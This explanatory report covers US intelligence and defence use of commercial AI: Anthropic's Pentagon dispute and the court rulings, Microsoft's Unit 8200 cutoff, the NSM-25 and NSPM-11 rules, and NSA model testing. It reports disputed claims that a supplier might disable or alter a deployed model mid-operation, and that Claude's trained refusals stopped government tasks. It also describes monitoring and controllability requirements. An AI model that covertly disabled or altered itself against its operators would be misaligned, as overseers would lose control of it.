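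### Renting computers and models

Intelligence agencies first came to depend on commercial suppliers for data storage. In 2013 the CIA hired Amazon to run a private cloud, made up of computers the agency rents instead of owning, and in 2020 it added four more companies, including Microsoft and Google. Agencies then came to depend on suppliers for frontier models. Few organisations could afford to train one, and agencies could run them on clouds they already rented. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote that the government was one of the biggest buyers of this technology but could not reproduce it and would find it hard to give up.

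American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said the department had been wrong to rely on a single model (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He thought this would have been wrong even without a dispute, because another company might have overtaken that model within months.

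### What a usage policy does

A usage policy is the part of a supplier's terms that lists what customers may not do with the product. Besides having a usage policy, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and in the commercial version it runs software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene.

Claude Gov has weaker versions of these controls. Its monitoring software gives each request a risk score but can't block any, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks targets and attacks them without a human decision.

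Suppose an analyst gives Claude Gov the location records of 50,000 Americans and asks which of them attended a protest. Anthropic's usage policy forbids this, but the company can't read the request. The model might refuse because of its training. If it complies, Anthropic will learn of the breach only if someone with access to the system reports it.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

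Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for limiting autonomous weapons and surveillance. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model could remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but it would strengthen his objection to surveillance.

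Amodei and Michael exchanged draft contract language by email from December until early March. Their emails stayed polite, but the public dispute became harsher. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" term, and he said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

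On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the department needs it. Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he had already offered to help it move to another supplier.

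The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments that needed time to replace it. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed the formal findings. Michael was still negotiating the following morning, when he wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

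### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two similar laws that differ in a few important words. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law, 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
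| Court that heard the case | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the first designation on 26 March, along with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. The appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the second. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the risk of a court managing the military's AI supply during an armed conflict. For most of the year, the Pentagon could therefore exclude Anthropic under one law but not the other.

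Lin's final ruling in August went against the government on almost every claim. She found that the whole official justification was a four-page memo by Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the department and its cloud providers test it first. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect.

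The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials were punishing the company for criticising them in public. The memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech and had penalised the company without a hearing. She also found that Section 3252 did not give Hegseth the power to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

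A month later the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

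The majority's reading of the law depended on the word "manipulate". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that trains its product to refuse certain tasks poses a supply-chain risk even if its intentions are good. Katsas responded to the point that an installed model can't change by writing that the military will need newer versions, and that Anthropic shapes each of them in training.

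He also rejected the constitutional claims. Hegseth had given Anthropic a chance to respond after the decision, which the majority thought was enough when the need was urgent. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" after words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", she read the word as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

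The two rulings conflict less on the supply-chain laws than they seem to. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because that law mentions an adversary and the law he was applying does not. The judges disagree mainly about why the Pentagon acted. Lin had the stronger evidence, since Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's behaviour in the press had raised the risk. But Anthropic's refusal and its public criticism came within days of each other, so it is difficult to know what Hegseth would have done if the company had refused quietly.

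On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who backed the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's first order had been waiting for the Washington case.

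### What the agencies did meanwhile

The Pentagon began removing Claude in March, with a 180-day deadline. On 10 September, about a week after the deadline, Michael told reporters that roughly 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. The work on Maven, Palantir's software for combining and analysing military intelligence, had moved months earlier. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC article that Prensa Libre republished as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

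Michael claimed that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to say the move went smoothly, and neither offered test results. Still, the department replaced its only classified frontier model in about seven months, so it was less dependent on Anthropic than it had feared.

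The intelligence agencies' own use is harder to trace. In April, press reports cited in Lin's ruling said the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model for defensive cybersecurity work. The NSA belongs to the department that had just excluded Anthropic. Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as a sign that it did not really fear sabotage. That interest may also show that officials who needed to find software flaws wanted the best model, regardless of Hegseth's view of Anthropic. Whether the NSA kept using Mythos after the summer is not public.

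It is also unclear what the CIA did. Trump's February order applied to the agency, but Lin suspended the order a month later, and the designation still in effect covers only the Pentagon's supply chain. The CIA, which wants several AI suppliers, therefore appears free to buy from Anthropic.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft acted after journalists found misuse, whereas Anthropic set its limits before it knew of any. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Leaked Microsoft files showed about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on the company's servers in the Netherlands, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. Sources in the unit said officers had used the calls to help choose bombing targets in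 Gaza.

In May, Microsoft announced that a review of its work for the Israeli military had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the August reports, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He wrote that Microsoft's terms do not allow mass surveillance of civilians.

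Microsoft could see how much storage the ministry rented, in which country, and which AI services it paid for. It also had its own contracts, accounts and staff emails. It did not open the stored files, because it promises customers to keep their content private. From the billing records alone, millions of intercepted calls would look much like a hospital's archive of scans. Smith acknowledged that the reporting had pointed the company to information it could not have obtained by looking at customers' data.

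Once Microsoft was convinced, it could act immediately because Unit 8200 was using computers that Microsoft ran, whereas the Pentagon had its own installed copies of Claude that Anthropic could not reach. A cloud supplier can therefore cut off a government's access, which explains why governments worry about this and why NSPM-11 directs American agencies to rule it out in their contracts.

But switching off the service probably didn't end the surveillance. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity.

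### Who should decide

Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers would never hold a "veto power" over the department. A good democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. If one company is allowed to refuse to help with surveillance because of its values, another could refuse to help defend an ally because its owner dislikes that ally.

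The practical argument against the limits is that they could make a supplier unreliable in a crisis. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, but a commander still should not have to wonder during a raid whether a supplier will object.

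The companies reply that a government can always buy from somebody else. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point to the appeals court in May, arguing that if Claude did not meet the Pentagon's needs, the Pentagon could decline to buy it without applying a label that damages the company's reputation. The government's best answer is that contractors build Claude into their own products, so it could still end up in military systems. That justifies telling contractors to keep Claude out of those systems, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop them from using it anywhere.

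Free-speech and civil liberties groups from across the political spectrum supported Anthropic in court. For example, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed a joint brief with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute. The trade association CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

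Anthropic's claim that the law has gaps is also plausible. American agencies have bought location records from commercial brokers without the warrant they would generally need to get them from a phone company. If an agency bought the records of a million phones, an analyst spending ten minutes on each would need about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. A model could review them in days, and the purchase would be no less lawful. In the 1960s, the NSA likewise began searching telegrams by computer under an arrangement made in the age of paper tape.

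Hegseth's complaint about a veto was most accurate while Claude was the Pentagon's only classified model. With several suppliers, a refusal by one is only an inconvenience. But competition also weakens the suppliers' limits, because an agency can take a task that one company forbids to another that allows it. Similar pressure led ITT to give the Army its telegrams in 1945.

Most oversight would still be needed even if every supplier respected the same limit. Anthropic's restriction on surveillance protected only Americans, while Microsoft's covered civilians anywhere. Neither the public nor Congress chose between these rules, and a company can change its own when it wants a contract. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its restrictions for the Pentagon. A supplier also can't question the officer who ordered the surveillance or make the agency hand over its files, and the people under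 surveillance can't appeal to the supplier.

Nguyen concluded that Congress should set the limits, write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law and pay for independent testing. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and the article's other contributor, agreed that Congress should watch national security uses of AI closely, but noted concerns that parts of the administration might not feel bound by Congress's rules. A law would at least let an inspector general with access to the agency's records check whether analysts had obeyed it, while Anthropic could not check whether they had followed its usage policy.

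## US rules for AI in intelligence work, 2024–2026

Most American rules specific to AI in intelligence work come from the president, and a later president can cancel them. Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, and Donald Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Biden's rules listed uses of AI that agencies should avoid and set out how to check the risky ones. Trump's rules focus on faster adoption and on suppliers, and leave most of the detail about risky uses to a later policy that doesn't appear to be public.

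### Biden's memorandum and framework

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set three aims: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use AI for national security with safeguards, and to build international rules for it. Biden also warned that the country could lose ground to competitors if agencies were slow to use AI. The White House set out the detailed rules in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). They applied to AI in national security systems, including tools already in use.

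The framework banned nine uses of AI. For example, agencies could not use it to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Some of the bans were narrower than they sounded. Because one ban used the word "solely", an agency could still count attendance at a protest as one factor among several. Two others covered only unlawful discrimination and unlawful limits on free speech or access to legal counsel, which agencies already had to avoid.

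The framework called a larger group of uses "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, civil liberties, privacy or safety. It presumed that seven kinds of activity were high-impact, including classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action.

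The rules also classed finished intelligence analysis produced only by AI as high-impact, and required agencies to warn readers how it was made. That rule was still in force in April 2026, when the CIA disclosed its first report produced without human involvement. The report should therefore have carried a warning if the agency distributed it.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to adopt twelve minimum practices. It had to assess the tool's purpose, benefits, risks and data, and drop the tool if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. It had to test the tool in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. Other practices included checking for harmful bias, training operators, guarding against overreliance on the tool and monitoring it in use.

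Each agency had to have a chief AI officer and a governance board of senior officials. The chief AI officer had to promote AI, manage its risks and either chair the board or choose who did. The officer could also waive a minimum practice for a particular tool for up to a year if the practice would increase risks to safety or privacy, unacceptably impede critical operations or gravely damage national security. The officer could then renew the waiver. This was a weakness, because an officer under pressure to introduce a tool could exempt it from a test it was likely to fail.

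The framework partly made up for this by requiring records. The officer had to report each waiver to the national security adviser within three days and review all waivers annually. Agencies also sent the adviser an annual inventory of their high-impact uses. The inventory was not public, but the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence had to publish the number of waivers each year. Privacy officers had to describe the waivers in reports that by law also go to Congress.

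There is little public evidence of how well these rules worked. Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin the minimum practices. That deadline fell three months after Biden left office, and for the next 13 months the rules depended on an administration that later described NSM-25 as a burden.

### Trump's four pillars

NSPM-11 has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, the White House tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". It also wants to close the gap between publicly available models and those available inside the agencies.

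Adaptation means agencies should normally start with commercial or open-source AI and fit it to their work. They may build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, and should share the results with other agencies where possible.

The third pillar, assurance, requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing when conditions change. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, while controllability depends on monitoring and correcting the system. These requirements apply to all the AI that agencies adopt, whereas Biden's minimum practices were compulsory mainly for high-impact uses. The assurance requirements describe qualities rather than procedures, and Trump did not specify how reliable a system has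 to be.

Under NSPM-11's accountability rules, agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. Small Wars Journal (2026) pointed out that the memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" without specifying who will provide it.

The surveillance ban adds little to existing law. It does not cover the lawful surveillance that worried Anthropic, such as AI searches of purchased location records.

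### New terms for suppliers

The law firm Crowell & Moring predicted in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the four pillars would probably become requirements in government contracts. One requirement is already fairly specific. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which staff depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

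The word "capability" sets a stricter standard than a promise not to switch the model off, because a supplier that runs the model on its own computers would still be able to do so. An installed copy that the supplier can't reach, like the Pentagon's copies of Claude, avoids this problem. NSPM-11 allows agencies to rely on "contractual clauses or other means", so a promise may be enough in practice, although it would be a weaker protection in a crisis.

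The rule could also delay security repairs. A supplier that finds a flaw may not be able to make a major repair to the agency's copy until an official approves it. If approval takes three months, the agency will be using a model with a known security flaw and will fall behind the public version, which conflicts with the aim of rapid adoption.

It is less clear whether the rule covers a model trained to refuse certain tasks, because the supplier delivered it in that form and did not alter or disable anything afterwards. An agency could still reject such a model as not steerable enough.

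The order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against NSPM-11's policies also covers their work as subcontractors. An agency can end a contract for default, if the supplier has broken its terms, or for convenience, even if the supplier has met them. Trump did not define how many incidents make a pattern or provide for the company to have a hearing.

Many readers took this as a response to Anthropic, which is plausible given the timing. But NSPM-11 does not contain the "any lawful use" term that Pete Hegseth had demanded from AI companies. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses can't tell from the text whether it risks losing its contracts.

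Under Trump's rules, an agency head may grant a waiver to keep an excluded company as a supplier for up to a year, for instance because of operational need or to test its products. The head must personally report the exception to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. Waivers under Biden instead let agencies skip a safeguard.

Agencies must also be able to bring in advanced models quickly from several vendors. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House blamed NSM-25 for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The Pentagon did rely on one frontier model for classified work, but this went against NSM-25, in which the White House (2024) had ordered officials to recommend purchasing changes that would help inexperienced companies compete and give the government a wide range of AI systems. The Pentagon was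 already reducing its dependence by May 2026, a month before NSPM-11, when it had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks.

### What Trump kept, dropped and added

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | A responsible human chain of command | Commanders and agency heads accountable | Kept |
| Classified annex | Yes | Yes, within 90 days | Kept |
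| Yearly review of agency guidance | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Testing of agencies' own AI | Each agency tests its high-impact uses | Standard methods for national security AI | Kept and standardised |
| Several suppliers | Encouraged competition | Orders quick access to several vendors' models | Strengthened |
| Banned uses | Nine specific bans | Broad bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance | Mostly dropped |
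| High-impact uses | Twelve minimum practices | None listed; governance policy to follow | Dropped, but could return |
| AI officers and boards | Required | Not mentioned | Requirement dropped |
| Inventory of uses | Yearly, to the national security adviser | Not mentioned | Dropped, but could return |
| Public count of waivers | Yearly | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Supplier's power to disable a system | No specific rule | Agencies must prevent it | Added |
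| Companies that act against policy | No specific rule | Agencies end their contracts, with exceptions of up to a year | Added |

Agencies can keep positions and records that the framework no longer requires. ODNI still has a chief AI officer, for example, and an agency may keep an inventory because it finds one useful. But an inspector general can no longer cite the framework to demand to see that inventory.

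### A model that flags people for surveillance

Suppose a counterterrorism agency wants a model that searches travel, phone and bank records and flags people for surveillance. The model will scan a million people, 100 of whom are involved in terrorist plots. It flags 90 of the plotters, but also 1% of everyone else, which is 9,999 people. Fewer than 1% of the people it flags are plotters.

Under Biden's framework, the agency would first check the list of banned uses, which would rule out a model that flagged people solely for attending protests but not one that treated attendance as one of twenty signals. The agency's model would count as high-impact because it labels people as suspected terrorists in a way that could affect their freedom, so the agency would have to follow the minimum practices.

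The realistic test would matter most. If the developer tried the model on 1,000 plotters and 1,000 ordinary people, the model would flag 900 plotters and 10 ordinary people, so about 99% of its flags would be correct. A test on a group closer to the real population, where plotters are extremely rare, would reveal the 9,999 false flags. The agency would then have to decide whether finding 90 plotters justified those mistakes. It might require a second source of evidence before anyone began surveillance.

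The agency would also have to check whether the model wrongly flagged one ethnic group more often than others. Analysts would learn how often the model's flags were wrong, and a named official would be accountable for decisions based on the flags. The model would then appear in the annual inventory. If the chief AI officer waived the bias check, the national security adviser would learn the reasons within three days, but the public would see only the total number of waivers.

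Under NSPM-11, the agency would have to make sure that the surveillance was lawful and authorised and that the model was reliable. A system counts as reliable if it performs "as required", so this model would pass if the agency had asked for one that wrongly flags no more than 1% of people. The memorandum does not itself require the agency to weigh the number of people wrongly flagged against the number of plotters found, compare results across ethnic groups or bring in an evaluator who did not build the model. The new testing methods and governance policy could restore some or all of these steps.

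Under NSPM-11, the agency would have to make sure that its supplier could not switch the model off. If the supplier had repeatedly acted against the administration's AI policy, the agency head would have to end its contract or report an exception to the White House. The memorandum does not require a similar report about the 9,999 false flags.

Neither set of rules changes surveillance law. The agency would generally still need an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to wiretap a flagged person in the United States for foreign intelligence. That order requires probable cause, and a flag with less than a 1% chance of being correct falls far short of it. The internal rules matter more for foreigners abroad and for Americans whose records the agency can search without asking a judge.

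### The September and October deadlines

Trump gave officials 90 days to complete four tasks and 120 days to complete or begin seven more.

| Due in 2026 | Task | Led by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of war |
| 3 September | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director |
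| 3 September | Issue the classified annex | Not specified |
| 3 September | Plan access to computing power, including an AI test range | President's science adviser and the budget director |
| 3 October | Update purchasing to bring in models from several vendors | Secretary of war, ODNI and agencies with intelligence units |
| 3 October | Develop partnerships with companies to protect their AI from theft and copying | Departments of War and Energy, ODNI and NSA |
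| 3 October | Begin exchanges of data and models between agencies | Departments of War and Energy, ODNI and NSA |
| 3 October | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management |
| 3 October | Create an AI training curriculum | Department of War and ODNI |
| 3 October | Write a strategy for AI risks, with basic security practices | Department of War, ODNI and NSA |
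| 3 October | Submit standard testing methods | Department of War, through the NSA, and ODNI |

The governance policy is the most important of these for intelligence work, because it could replace much of Biden's framework. Trump told officials to make it as consistent as appropriate with the budget office's April 2025 rules for civilian agencies, which also require minimum practices for high-impact AI. If officials followed that instruction closely, they will have brought back impact assessments and testing before use.

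Three months after the deadline, the policy doesn't appear to be public. The Committee on National Security Systems may have started late, since Trump ordered its re-establishment a week after signing NSPM-11 (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). It could also have finished on time and kept the policy secret. Biden had ordered officials to publish his framework as far as feasible, but Trump gave no such instruction for its replacement.

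He expected officials to publish the risk strategy and, where appropriate, the testing methods. White House advisers must review both first, and the memorandum sets no deadline for that review. The annex is classified, so the public will not see it.

Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, has had more attention. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest version known to be public, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains guidelines to make failures less likely and less harmful. The directive matters for intelligence because Biden's framework left AI in weapons to it, and intelligence agencies supply much of the information used to choose targets.

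Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to study how changes to the directive might endanger American troops. He worried that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an accident with a hastily introduced weapon, which would give adversaries a reason to cause such an accident. He asked Hegseth for answers by 26 June. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes Gallego as saying that weaker reviews would risk friendly fire as well as harm to civilians. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive.

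### Did Trump remove the guardrails?

Interpretations of NSPM-11 differ widely, even between Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, the two contributors to one commentary. Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, calls the new approach "assured intelligence". In his view, a government that can't build frontier models has to find ways to trust models built by others. It can do this by testing models before use, monitoring them afterwards, buying from competing suppliers and writing its demands into contracts. He therefore sees speed and safeguards "as joint requirements rather than a trade-off".

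Nguyen is right that NSPM-11 orders much of what this requires, including the test range and standard methods. But the order is only a first step, and the test range depends on funding from Congress. Nguyen also expects independent evaluation, which does not appear in the memorandum. Biden's framework required it for high-impact uses, where practicable.

He also overstates the contrast with the old rules, under which national security agencies were already supposed to do much of the testing themselves. He describes Biden's approach as sending frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, and Trump's as bringing the tests in-house. Under NSM-25, the civilian body tested models for dangers to the public, while each agency was responsible for evaluating AI for its own national security use. The NSA also had orders to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

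Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks NSPM-11 keeps more of the previous policy than it changes. Both presidents wanted humans to remain responsible for military AI, and he considers the update to the weapons directive sensible and already expected. The text supports him on general aims, since both memorandums call for faster purchasing, more technical staff, closer work with industry and respect for civil liberties.

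Horowitz is less convincing on the rules agency staff would have to follow. Under NSM-25, an official introducing the surveillance model had to check a list of banned uses and write an assessment. NSPM-11 contains no such list and requires no assessment. Horowitz's own main doubt is whether this administration respects outside checks, as leaders must in a system that relies on accountable commanders.

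The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump paid "lip service" to rights while discarding the concrete steps that protected them. The text of the memorandum, NSPM-11, largely supports this criticism. It rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" immediately but allowed 90 days for a new governance policy, so Trump accepted a gap of up to three months in the government-wide rules.

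EPIC's case has limits, because the old framework contained loopholes and waivers, and the new policy may restore some of the old protections. Other rules also remain in force. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for the 2026 financial year, some of which require the Pentagon to develop standards for its use of AI. Congress imposed those duties, so Trump could not cancel them in a memorandum. They cover the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, but not the CIA.

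EPIC also objected that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens". Surveillance law protects the privacy of "US persons", who include permanent residents. The memorandum's wording is careless at best, and an agency might take it to mean that permanent residents' privacy matters less. But the wording can't remove their rights, because the memorandum also requires agencies to follow applicable law. Its ban on unlawful surveillance isn't limited to citizens.

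Other reactions to NSPM-11 depend on which earlier policy they compare it with. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compares it with Biden's NSM-25 and describes a decisive shift from caution to speed. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) compares it with Trump's hands-off AI policy of 2025 and describes it as more restrained, citing the testing requirements and the surveillance ban. Both can be right, because NSPM-11 has more safeguards than Trump's earlier policy but fewer specific ones than NSM-25.

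Judging by the published text, EPIC has the strongest case, because the rules replaced specific duties that protected people from an agency's mistakes with specific duties that mostly protect the agency from its suppliers. A public governance policy with strong minimum practices would strengthen Horowitz's case.

Safeguards written into law, as Nguyen wants, would not change with each president. The Senate Armed Services Committee took a step in that direction on 10 June, when it approved a defence bill with rules on military AI and autonomous weapons. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the bill emphasises human judgment and responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its rules are for the military, so safeguards on a CIA model that flags people for surveillance would still depend mainly on the president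 and the agency.

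## Intelligence officials as testers and policymakers for commercial AI

NSPM-11 governs the AI that national security agencies use. Three days before signing it, President Trump gave the NSA a role in testing models that companies planned to sell to other customers. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy at the White House. Intelligence officials, who had mostly been customers of the AI industry, now had some say in what it could release.

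### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the order after Anthropic announced in April that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. In the text published in the Federal Register, he gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks.

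A benchmark is a set of tasks used to measure and compare models. In a hacking benchmark, a model might have to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it and spread through a simulated network. A model whose score passes the threshold becomes a covered frontier model. Trump left "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Taken literally, that phrase covers only the choice of threshold, but the law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), took it to cover the designation of each model as well.

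The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's civilian standards body, advises on designing the benchmark, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about the threshold. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, pointed out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body like NIST.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", which the developer and officials choose together. For example, a company that planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 September could give the government access from 2 August, and the public might get access several weeks after the banks. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking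 the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

Trump added that nothing in this section of the order lets officials require a licence or other advance permission to release a model. A commentary in Just Security pointed out that he could not have created a licensing system this way anyway, because he cited no law that allows one. But the disclaimer applies only to the section on testing, so other officials could still use powers they already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

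### The NSA and the civilian testers

The NSA already had a unit for this kind of work. Paul Nakasone, then its director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023 as part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The centre helps protect AI in national security systems and at defence contractors from theft and tampering, and it publishes advice on using AI securely. Biden's 2024 memorandum also told it to develop classified tests of whether models could help hackers. Trump's order does not mention the centre, but it is the obvious place for the new benchmark unless the NSA moves the work to its planned AI mission centre.

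NIST has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which examines models under voluntary agreements with developers and can publish its findings. In September 2025, for example, it released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and explained how it had compared them with American ones. Outside researchers could read the methods and dispute the results, which they can't do with a classified benchmark.

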